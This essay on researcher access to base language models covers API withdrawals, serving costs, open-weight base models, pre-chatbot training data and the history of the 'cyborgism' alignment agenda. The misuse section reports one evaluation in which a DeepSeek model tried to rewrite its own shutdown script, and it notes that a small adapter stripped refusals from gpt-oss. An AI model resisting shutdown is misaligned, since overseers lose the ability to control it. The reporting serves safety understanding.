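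OpenAI cited declining usage when it announced the shutdown of davinci-002. It had probably contributed to the decline by ending new fine-tuning, the model's main use, 11 months earlier. When OpenAI discontinued Codex, a spokesperson stressed that it had been a free, limited beta. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, accepted this as part of the explanation but thought that giving developers three days' notice would damage their trust in OpenAI.

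Fear of misuse is another plausible reason, because base models are not trained to refuse harmful requests. This is an inference, since OpenAI did not give this reason in its shutdown notices. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic defend restrictions on weights as a way to prevent misuse. That argument is weaker for an API, where the company can monitor requests and block users.

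Companies may also worry about competitors. Bucknall and Trager describe model imitation, in which a developer cheaply improves a model by training it on a better model's outputs, though rivals can already do this with public chat models. They also quote OpenAI's explanation that it withheld details of GPT-4's size and training because of competition and safety. This shows a general reluctance to help rivals, but it doesn't show that OpenAI withheld base models for that reason.

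### The cost of keeping an old model running

Antra Tessera estimated the costs in *Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference*, written after Anthropic announced that it would end general API access to that model. Claude 3 Opus is a chat model, but a base model of the same size would need much the same hardware. Anthropic does not publish the relevant figures, so Tessera had to guess the model's size and the company's discounts:

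1. A model with about a trillion parameters needs 32 Nvidia H200 chips, at roughly $25,000 a month.
2. These chips can generate about 20 replies at once.
3. If Anthropic could start and stop them instantly and pay only while they ran, it would break even with the chips busy just 7% of the time.

Tessera estimated that loading the model could in practice take from tens of seconds to minutes, so Anthropic would have to keep chips ready for sudden demand. To see how many users 32 chips could serve, Tessera used 18 months of personal usage records to simulate many people with the same habits. Tessera wanted to be 95% confident that no more than 20 of them would ever need a reply at the same moment.

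| Assumption, added to those above it | Users served |
|---|---|
| People use the model independently | about 250 |
| They work at similar times of day | 75 |
| One session makes another soon afterwards more likely | 50 |
| News and trends slightly synchronise their interest | 25 |

Even with 25 users, the simulation produced hour-long outages a couple of times a week. Most people would use the model less than Tessera did, so it might support more users in practice.

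The greatest cost is the income those chips could have earned with a newer model. If 7% use brings in $25,000 a month, full use would bring in about $357,000. Tessera assumed a current model would keep the chips busy 70% of the time and a research service 25%. That 45-point difference is worth about $161,000 a month, within Tessera's range of $120,000 to $170,000. This estimate assumes chips are scarce enough that the newer model would need these ones.

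Automated experiments are harder to accommodate than conversations because they send thousands of requests at once. Tessera estimated that one such study would occupy all 32 chips for 13 hours. But the calculation multiplies 400 samples by 200, while the post describes only about 20 versions of the experiment. With 20 versions, the job would take about 80 minutes. The post also quotes speculation by the chat model Claude Sonnet 4 that research access would cost $200,000 to $400,000 a month.

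### Proposals for research access

Tessera concluded that people using a model by hand, through a chat window or Loom, are profitable even in small numbers. Anthropic could therefore let them sign up automatically, pay normal prices and send up to about five requests a minute, and review only those who wanted to run large experiments. Within that limit, a Loom user could generate four continuations a minute, even if each counted as a separate request. Anthropic could also admit just 100 to 200 new researchers a week. For the longer term, Tessera proposed a slower, separate system for research, with queues and scheduled hours, which could cut costs by 60–80%. An independent non-profit could run it without publishing the weights.

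Bucknall and Trager had proposed a broader research API in October 2023, after reviewing 66 safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used only open models, five only APIs, and one a model its own institution had built. Seven interviewees, all primarily academics, said access was often the main factor in whether a project went ahead. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions available and offer related models with different amounts of fine-tuning, which could let outsiders compare a base model directly with its chat version. More trusted researchers would get deeper access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements.

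The companies have only partly met these requests. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but kept it on its website for paying users and on the API by request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promised to grant requests liberally but did not commit to doing the same for every future model, because costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. The update does not mention Tessera's proposal.

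OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down. In July 2026 it also announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics. Axios points out that the programme does not include access to weights and training data, which many researchers who study AI itself had asked for.

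## Open-weight base models as replacements

Open-weight base models protect users from the kind of withdrawal that ended access to OpenAI's base models, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped serving its flagship model V4-Pro and sent all requests for it to a newer model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Anyone with enough hardware can still run V4-Pro because DeepSeek published the weights. Open-weight base models take more work and money to run, though, and the newer ones may not behave like davinci or code-davinci-002.

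### Base models available to download

The table covers the main families, plus OpenAI's gpt-oss. "Active" is the number of parameters used to compute each token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Trinity Large, for example, has 256 experts and uses four per token.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active | Licence | Base version published |
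|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | all | Meta's own | yes |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Alibaba | up to 235 billion | varies | Apache 2.0 | smaller sizes only |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 7 or 32 billion | all | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | modified MIT | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | OpenAI | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Apache 2.0 | no |
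| Trinity Large (2026) | Arcee AI | 400 billion | 13 billion | Apache 2.0 | yes, two |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 13 billion | MIT | yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (2026) | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | MIT | apparently not |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own | apparently not |

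The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use. Moonshot's licence for K2 adds one condition, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). A company must display the name "Kimi K2" if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. No research group is likely to reach either limit.

Some developers that used to publish base versions seem to have stopped. DeepSeek lists downloads for both V4 base models, but its model card for V4.1-Flash, as copied in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*, reports test scores for a base version without linking to one. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists two versions, neither of them a base model. Moonshot still offers *Kimi-K2-Base*, but its page for *Kimi K3* advertises only the "full Kimi K3 model weights".

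DeepSeek's omission has done little harm to base-model users so far. In the company's own tests, V4-Pro's base version beat V4.1-Flash's on 12 of 16 text benchmarks. On a test of factual recall, V4-Pro's base scored 55.2 and V4.1-Flash's scored 42.3.

A new version number doesn't always mean a new base model. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the top-ranked open model that October, on the previous version's base and spent much more on reinforcement learning.

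### What it takes to run one

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a common server with eight 80 GB processors. Rounding each parameter to one byte halves the requirement to 405 GB but slightly changes the model's probabilities.

| Base model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Fewest 80 GB processors |
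|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 2 | 64 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | about 1 | 284 GB | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 405 GB | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 1 | 1,600 GB | 20 |

A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token. V4-Flash does about a thirtieth of Llama's arithmetic per token, but all 284 GB must stay in memory.

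The processors also need memory for the intermediate results that let branches share a prompt. Llama 3.1 405B stores about half a megabyte per token, so a tree of 100,000 different tokens takes about 52 GB. DeepSeek puts V4.1-Flash's main store at 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4-Flash's. Even on V4-Flash, the same tree would take less than half a gigabyte, which makes it practical to keep many branches ready to extend.

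Few individuals own such a machine, so most would either rent one or pay a hosting service by the token. Eight processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $24 an hour. DeepInfra charges $0.30 per million prompt tokens for V4.1-Flash, $0.06 for prompt tokens it has recently processed, and $1.20 for generated tokens. A session with six rounds of four 100-token continuations, starting from a 4,000-token prompt, uses about 102,000 prompt tokens and 2,400 generated ones. It would cost 3.3 cents at the full rate, or about one cent if the service reused everything it could. The $24 would buy at least 700 such sessions, far more than one person could read in an hour.

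But DeepInfra's price is for the chat version. Hosting services can charge so little because many customers share each machine, but base models attract few customers. Hyperbolic, a company that rents out AI processors, hosted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but a service like that can end as abruptly as OpenAI's did. A host may also run a chat model behind an interface that accepts plain text to continue, so users have to check which version they are getting.

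Renting a server lets users control which version of a model they run, and they can save a copy of the exact weights to repeat an experiment years later. The free program vLLM can load any of these models and accept requests in the format of OpenAI's old completions API, so most versions of Loom can connect to it. A group could keep the cost reasonable by sharing a server for a few scheduled hours a week.

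### How assistant text gets into a base model

GPT-3's training text predates ChatGPT. Newer base models are trained on text that includes chatbot transcripts, articles about chatbots, and chatbot answers that people posted on forums without attribution. They learn to continue these documents along with everything else.

A small amount of such text can strongly affect how a base model continues certain prompts. If chatbot transcripts made up only 0.1% of the training text but half of all documents that open with a polite question and a line break, a well-calibrated model would correctly continue that opening as an assistant half the time. A user could try to avoid this by dating the document to 2015 or by choosing a form that chatbots rarely write, such as the minutes of a meeting.

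Developers also add assistant-like text on purpose. Near the end of pretraining, they usually gradually shrink the adjustments to the network, a step called annealing, and often switch to selected data that includes instructions with answers and text written by other models. The result still counts as a base model because it has not had a separate chat-training stage.

Arcee AI published two base versions of Trinity Large from the same training run. TrueBase is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into training, before any annealing or instruction data. *Trinity-Large-Base* had 17 trillion tokens and the full annealing. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* notes that almost every other open release comes after these steps. TrueBase has none of the instruction data that developers add, but its training data still includes chatbot text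 from the web. It also had 7 trillion fewer tokens of training, so it probably knows less, and a difference between the two versions could come from the amount of training as well as from the instruction data.

### A stylistic test with davinci-002

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) could not rule out that Llama and other recent base models were trained on the output of earlier language models. They treat davinci-002 as comparatively clean and liken it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests spread radioactive contamination.

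They took texts from a varied collection of contemporary British English, gave each model the first 500 words, and compared its continuation with the real one. A program counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and combined them into scores on six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. For each dimension *d*, they calculated

$$b_d=\frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\mathrm{SE}(i_d)},\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

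The numerator is the average difference between the human continuation and the model's. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts, which accounts for people's style also drifting. A model that differs by 3 units on one dimension, 4 on another and 0 on the rest has an overall distance *B* of 5.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in English, with a stylistic shift comparable to the one between two halves of the same human text. davinci-002 also did very well, especially on a dimension that measures how much a text relies on its reader knowing the situation, where most other models made references too explicit. It still shifted the style significantly on three of the six dimensions. The instruct version of Llama failed completely on some texts that the base version continued well.

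If contamination were the main influence on style, davinci-002 should have beaten Llama. But Llama is probably much larger, and its greater ability could have hidden the effect. The test also measures average style, so a model that occasionally slips into an assistant's voice could still do well. Finally, the test covers English well but not other languages. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech, and the best chat model's distance in Czech was about as large as the worst model's in English.

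Experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey provide more direct evidence. The base versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Olmo 3 32B showed almost no self-recognition, although both were released after ChatGPT. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not measure how often a base model starts writing like an assistant. To measure that, researchers could give the same ambiguous openings to base models from different years and count the continuations that offer help, refuse a request or mention being an AI. Running this test on Trinity's two base versions would give some idea of what the late instruction data adds.

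### Turning a reasoning model back into a base model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but only in versions trained to reason and follow instructions. Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller model converted into a non-reasoning base model (VentureBeat, *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*).

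Morris fine-tuned the model to continue ordinary text again, using a low-rank adapter. This method adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix instead of changing each weight freely. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 16 × (2,880 + 2,880) = 92,160 weights, compared with about 8.3 million in the full matrix. According to the model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, Morris adapted parts of just three layers, training 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total. The rationale is that post-training may leave most of the original model intact, so a small change could be enough to recover it.

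The converted model continues arbitrary text, and VentureBeat describes its output as freer and less censored. This shows that the assistant's habits are easy to displace, but the original probabilities may not have returned, because the adapter learned from new text without access to OpenAI's original base model. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the converted model with that base model. Someone could test the method on Olmo 3 by converting its chat version in the same way and measuring how closely the result matches the published base model. Loom users would mainly need to know whether the converted model regains the base model's variety, including variety in what its continuations say.

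### Models trained only on older text

Another way to avoid chatbot text is to train on documents written before chatbots existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Similar projects in other languages include *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) for Polish from before 1918 and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese.

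Luo and colleagues compared several such models with modern ones on three tests. The first two consist of school science questions, and the third involves choosing the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday situation. A model that guessed would score about 25% on each.

| Base model | Parameters | Text up to | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
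| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The best historical model is slightly ahead of the largest GPT-2 and far behind a small modern model. Part of the gap with the modern model comes from the wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable everyday situations in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

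Poor scanning is another handicap. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a twin of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on modern web text. talkie did worse than its twin on average, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. talkie-lm offers the twin for download, so others can study what web text does to a base model.

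Keeping later text out is difficult. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into talkie. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to periodicals that the library had dated by their first issue, so volumes from decades later got through. In their recall test, the historical models described at most 0.9% of events from after their cutoff dates. That figure is less reassuring for the base versions, which could describe fewer than 10% of events from before the cutoffs. Such leaks matter much more to a historian than to someone who wants to avoid chatbot text, since a volume from 1964, for example, predates chatbots like ChatGPT.

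Chat training can reintroduce the style of a modern assistant. Levine and colleagues took their first chat examples for talkie from etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used Claude to judge the model's replies. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. The base version avoids this problem because it has no chat training.

For alignment research, the chief drawback of a model with a 1930 cutoff is that its training data contains nothing about computers, so a later cutoff would be more useful. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a family with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, built so that financial forecasts can't draw on knowledge of the future. The training data of a 2021 model of this kind would cover neural networks but predate ChatGPT. According to Luo and colleagues, though, the largest models with such yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters,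 about a hundredth of Llama 405B's size. Nobody has yet published a large, clean base model with a cutoff just before chatbots became common.

### Open models and the strongest closed ones

Public comparisons of open and closed models nearly always use chat versions. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one programming benchmark and trails them on harder tasks.

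| Test | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

By October, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, to which Brand and Lambert compare newer open models.

These scores are weak evidence of which company has the best base model, because much of a model's success at such tasks comes from post-training. Companies with closed models don't publish scores for their base versions. V4-Pro's base version may well be stronger than the GPT-4 base model that janus found useful in 2023, but no one has published a comparison. If it is stronger, janus's experience suggests that it could also be harder to steer than GPT-3.

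### Misuse and models without refusals

A base model run privately has no trained refusals and no provider watching for abuse, which is more worrying the more capable the model is. V4.1-Flash's chat version scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5, though it did much worse on a test of exploiting them.

Withholding the base version gives little protection once a developer has published the chat version's weights, so the larger decision is whether to release any weights. Morris's small adapter made gpt-oss less restricted, and people with worse intentions can use the same technique. A published base model saves them that step, but they would still have to prompt it skilfully or train it to follow instructions.

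DeepSeek set out rules for that decision in December 2026. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

- If a model is weaker than the strongest existing open model in an area, DeepSeek can release it.
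- If it matches or exceeds that model, it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights.

DeepSeek will test models it is considering for open release without the filters on its own service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. Removing the filters still leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so a realistic assessment would also test the base version or a copy with the refusals trained away.

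The policy has separate approvals for hosted services and downloads, so DeepSeek could keep a frontier base model's weights private and still give researchers monitored access, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4 base model. Those researchers would again depend on the company to keep the model running.

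## What the agenda produced from 2023 to 2026

Keeping base models available helps alignment research only if people can do useful work with them. By the standard Dupuis and janus set in *Cyborgism*, the agenda needed to produce research results, some of a new kind, and tools that alignment researchers used.

### Where janus started from

janus's record at the time was modest. GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful", partly because it was too weak and partly because alignment is a hard field to contribute to. It could describe coherent alignment proposals with many moving parts, in the manner of Paul Christiano, and was good at naming the abstractions in them. janus also used it to draft forum posts from outlines. It was not strong enough to be much use for turning informal ideas into formal ones.

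This verdict is based on less use of GPT-3 than janus's reputation might suggest. janus worked intensively with the model for about six months, then concentrated on communicating with people and used it only occasionally for brainstorming. janus called the interruption largely a mistake and planned to return to intensive use.

janus thought the indirect benefits were much larger. Long sessions had taught janus how language models behave, brought odd behaviour to light and provided practice for steering stronger models later. janus made two predictions. The next generation of models would be significantly more useful for alignment research directly, and cyborgism would keep giving its users knowledge about AI that other people lacked.

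janus's favourable verdict on GPT-4's base model gives the first prediction some support, though janus did not name a research result that came out of those two sessions.

### Essays, a training stream and Pantheon

The essay was well received. A LessWrong moderator selected it for wider promotion, though the plan had few results at that point, and explained that people often treat "use AI to help solve alignment" as one strategy when it is several. In the moderator's view, a plan to build an AI that solves alignment hides the hard part of the problem inside that AI. Cyborgism avoids this because the model would extend a person's thinking, as a calculator does.

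Most of the writing that followed appeared within five months. The table gives the scores that readers' votes produced on LessWrong.

| Post | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Cyborgism* | February 2023 | 335 |
| *Conversationism* | February 2023 | 50 |
| *The Compleat Cybornaut* | May 2023 | 66 |
| *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* | June 2023 | 31 |
| *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)* | June 2023 | 21 |
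| *Pantheon Interface* | July 2024 | 129 |

The first five and *Collective Identity* make up the Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* sequence. Dupuis co-wrote four of the six posts, and the pseudonymous writer ukc10014 also wrote or co-wrote four. janus is listed as an author of only the first. *The Compleat Cybornaut* introduces the subject to newcomers, and the two *Philosophical Cyborg* posts explore the use of language models in philosophy. The follow-up posts clearly reached fewer people, though votes measure interest rather than quality. The opening essay drew 20 comments on the Alignment Forum, and the other five drew none there.

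The second half of the original plan was to train researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had a cyborgism stream in summer 2023. Dupuis and janus also invited readers to a Discord server where they were organising a community. Outsiders would have trouble finding what people learned or tried there, so there was probably more activity than the published posts show.

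Pantheon, which Dupuis released with Sofia Vanhanen, was the agenda's main new tool. The user writes thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons read them and respond with questions and comments. If the user types "The agent should ask before doing anything surprising", one daemon might ask who decides what counts as a surprise. The user can answer or carry on writing.

In Pantheon, the person writes the main line of thought and AI daemons interrupt it, whereas Loom users mostly choose among passages the model has written. *Cyborgism* had suggested using a model in a similar way, to provoke unusual thoughts in a researcher who was stuck. Pantheon depends less on base models than Loom does, because a chat model can ask a good question without being able to continue every kind of document. It also avoids some of the reading that slows Loom users down, and leaves the argument in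 the researcher's own words, though it could still pull their attention towards whatever the daemons raise.

LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* lists 22 comments on the Pantheon announcement, so the tool attracted users, or at least curious readers. The comment count is no evidence that it improved anyone's research. A useful test would give researchers the same problem with and without the daemons, then have experts judge the resulting arguments without knowing which were produced with them.

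### Attention in the annual reviews

In late 2023, a yearly outside survey of AI safety research tentatively estimated that about six people were working on the agenda. It listed one output, the original statement of the agenda, and left out the rest of the sequence, so the survey's short lists can miss published work.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still included an entry for cyborgism. It named janus and Dupuis, listed Pantheon as the year's only output, and put question marks for the number of staff and the funder. Under "critiques" it listed only "self", presumably because the essay discusses its own possible failures. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information, so a question mark may mean only that nobody had published the information.

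Cyborgism no longer had an entry in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), although the review had grown to about 800 links from about 300 the year before. The agenda appears there as a cross-reference under "character training and persona steering", which covers attempts to shape the characters that models present.

The missing entry is weaker evidence of inactivity than it looks. Arb Research reorganised the list that year, sorting agendas more by type of solution and less by who led them, and cyborgism had always been closely tied to two people. The review also focused on papers and blog posts, leaving out most work that exists only on Discord or GitHub. The reviewers warn that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper's or researcher's relevance. Still, they went through every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post about AI, where new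 work on cyborgism would most likely have appeared.

Links to the original essay declined similarly. Its page lists nearly 90 posts and comments that refer to it, of which 57 date from 2023, 13 from 2024, 14 from 2025 and four from early 2026. A few are the same post published on two forums. Several of the later links come from retrospectives, including LessWrong's annual review for 2023, in which users vote on older posts. The voting results appeared in February 2025. By then, people were mostly citing the essay rather than adding to it.

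### Where the people went

Dupuis went on to work on tools for group discussion at Mosaic Labs. This continues an idea from the essay, which had proposed workflows to help several people think together, though in far more speculative terms.

janus turned towards the models themselves. Arb Research lists janus as one of the people working on character training, and also under "model psychopathology", the study of strange behaviour such as the effects of glitch tokens, odd strings that disrupt a model's output. In April 2026, LessWrong carried a conversation with Anima Labs, where janus works, about the inner experience that digital minds might have. The characters of chat models, which the 2023 essay had treated mainly as an obstacle, had become the subject of the research.

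Studying the models themselves made sense given janus's own assessment that long sessions with GPT-3 did little to advance alignment research but taught janus a lot about language models. It also narrowed the purpose of the work, because cyborgism was supposed to help with all alignment research and studying a model's character is only one kind.

Other people linked to the project moved instead towards more automation. Jacques Thibodeau commented on drafts of the essay and discussed cyborgism and alignment tools in a recording published in March 2023. Two years later, Thibodeau co-authored *Automating AI Safety*, which Arb Research lists among efforts to use existing models to improve and align later ones. Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who coined the word "cyborgism", also took up a different plan. The 2024 review describes Conjecture's approach as building software from small cognitive programs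 that people can understand, with the long-term aim of partly imitating human reasoning. Like cyborgism, this approach favours limited tools over independent agents, but Conjecture would build new systems instead of steering an unmodified base model.

Interest in better interfaces outlasted the original project. The topic page includes several essays by the researcher Sahil on designing interfaces for a future with AI, including *Live Machinery*. It also includes *LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?* (2024) by the alignment theorist Abram Demski. Demski worried that language models were much more helpful for programming than for alignment research, which could speed up the wrong field, and wanted safety researchers to work on closing the gap. The post received 148 points, the second-highest score among the posts most closely tied to the topic.

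Demski agrees with cyborgism's proponents about the problem, but not necessarily about the solution. A chat model that understood alignment theory well would meet the need Demski described, but Dupuis and janus would have worried about how much agency developers had added to make it a good assistant.

### Results that can be traced to the method

The clearest case is janus's essay "Simulators". According to janus, its concepts came out of long, unstructured use of GPT-3, although GPT-3 helped little with the writing. Later researchers have continued to use those concepts. Arb Research lists "Simulators" as related reading for character training, and Anthropic's persona selection model is a version of the view that a chat model plays a character. Some of the credit belongs to the method, judging by janus's account of where the ideas came from.

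janus also attributed the discovery of mode collapse to close, open-ended use of the models, and later experiments confirmed that chat training often narrows a model's outputs. Another observation janus reported was that a model can seem to work out its own situation while generating text. By 2025, Arb Research had listed 11 outputs on testing whether models understand their situation, but the list does not link these tests to janus. Researchers had other reasons to study the question, such as the fear that a model might behave well only when it knows it is being tested.

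janus's early account of step-by-step prompting belongs in the same group, since academic researchers had their own route to the technique.

All of these examples predate the February 2023 essay, so they are reasons to have tried cyborgism rather than results of it. They are also discoveries about language models, made by someone who used them a great deal. The essay's larger claim was that a person and a base model together would make progress on alignment problems that the person could not make alone. To show such a result, a researcher would need a record of what the model contributed, such as a saved tree showing where a useful definition or argument first appeared, and a reason to think the researcher would not have found it anyway. The annual reviews list no such result from the agenda.

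### Why there was so little

Janus attributed the limited results with GPT-3 to the model's weakness. That explanation was reasonable in 2023 but has become less convincing. If weakness had been the main obstacle, stronger models should have brought more results, but published work on the agenda declined as models improved. The explanation could still hold only if researchers lacked the right kind of strong model.

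OpenAI's withdrawal of its base models would have disrupted the work in 2023, just as new people were learning the method. But from 2024 a funded team could have run a large open-weight base model, so the loss of access explains the early years better than the later ones.

The agenda had so few people that even a large productivity gain for each of them would be hard to notice from outside. If six researchers each became 50% more productive, they would add the equivalent of three researchers to a field in which, by the 2024 estimates, more than 100 people worked on evaluating models alone. But a small staff does not by itself explain the agenda's almost empty entry. The same review credits Steven Byrnes, working alone on the brain's social instincts, with three outputs in 2024, and Transluce, with about six people, also with three, although these lists do not measure the quality or size of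 each output.

Dupuis and janus had considered keeping successful tools private, so the most useful ones might never appear in a review of public work. This can't be ruled out, but it would be more plausible if alignment researchers had published unusually good work and credited private tools for it, which they could do without revealing how the tools worked.

Better chat models may have made Loom less attractive to researchers. To benefit from Loom, a researcher had to find a base model, learn to prompt it and read many bad continuations. One reader whom the essay inspired to try Loom found it fun but sometimes frustrating, and asked for a video showing how janus used it. Meanwhile, chat models became better at answering technical questions, and people needed almost no training to use them. Even a researcher who believed that base models had more to offer might reasonably choose a chat model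 because it was immediately useful. This explanation fits the timing well, as well as Pantheon's move from choosing continuations to receiving comments.

The agenda itself may have been flawed. If John Wentworth was right that a shortage of ideas is not what holds researchers back, a lack of results would be expected. But the outcome would look much the same if the agenda had barely been tried. Telling these explanations apart would require a test with enough trained users, a strong base model and a comparison group using a chat model. The reviews record no such test.

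The small output most plausibly resulted from several of these causes together. The method was demanding, the few people who knew it best soon developed other interests, and an easier alternative kept improving. These causes are enough to explain the small output without assuming that the idea could never have worked, but there is little positive evidence that it did.

### Compared with AI agents

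Many other researchers pursued the approach that *Cyborgism* had warned against, and it produced far more research than cyborgism did. In January 2025, *Building AI Research Fleets*, a LessWrong post about organising research around many AI systems, scored slightly higher than Pantheon had. By late 2026, teams of AI agents had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. People sometimes guided this work closely, but they did not choose every paragraph the AI wrote.

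The comparison between agents and cyborgism is uneven. AI companies put enormous sums into agents, while the cyborgism entry in the 2024 review listed no funder. Agents have also done best on tasks where software can check the result, which it cannot do for the conceptual questions cyborgism was aimed at.

Agents have nevertheless begun to do some of the work at which janus was strongest, and they can try far more prompts than a person can read. In 2023, janus wrote that people could map the depths of new models only through "the dedication of entire human minds". The 2024 review described a tool from Transluce in which an AI agent searches another model for behaviour that the user specifies. Arb Research's list for 2025 adds Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and agents that audit models for alignment problems.

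It also needs some idea of what to look for, so a user who asks an agent to find deception will mostly learn about deception. Someone who reads widely without a target may still notice things nobody thought to specify, as janus did in finding mode collapse without looking for it. This is a smaller role for people than Dupuis and janus had in mind, because people would find new questions about models and leave much of the follow-up to machines.
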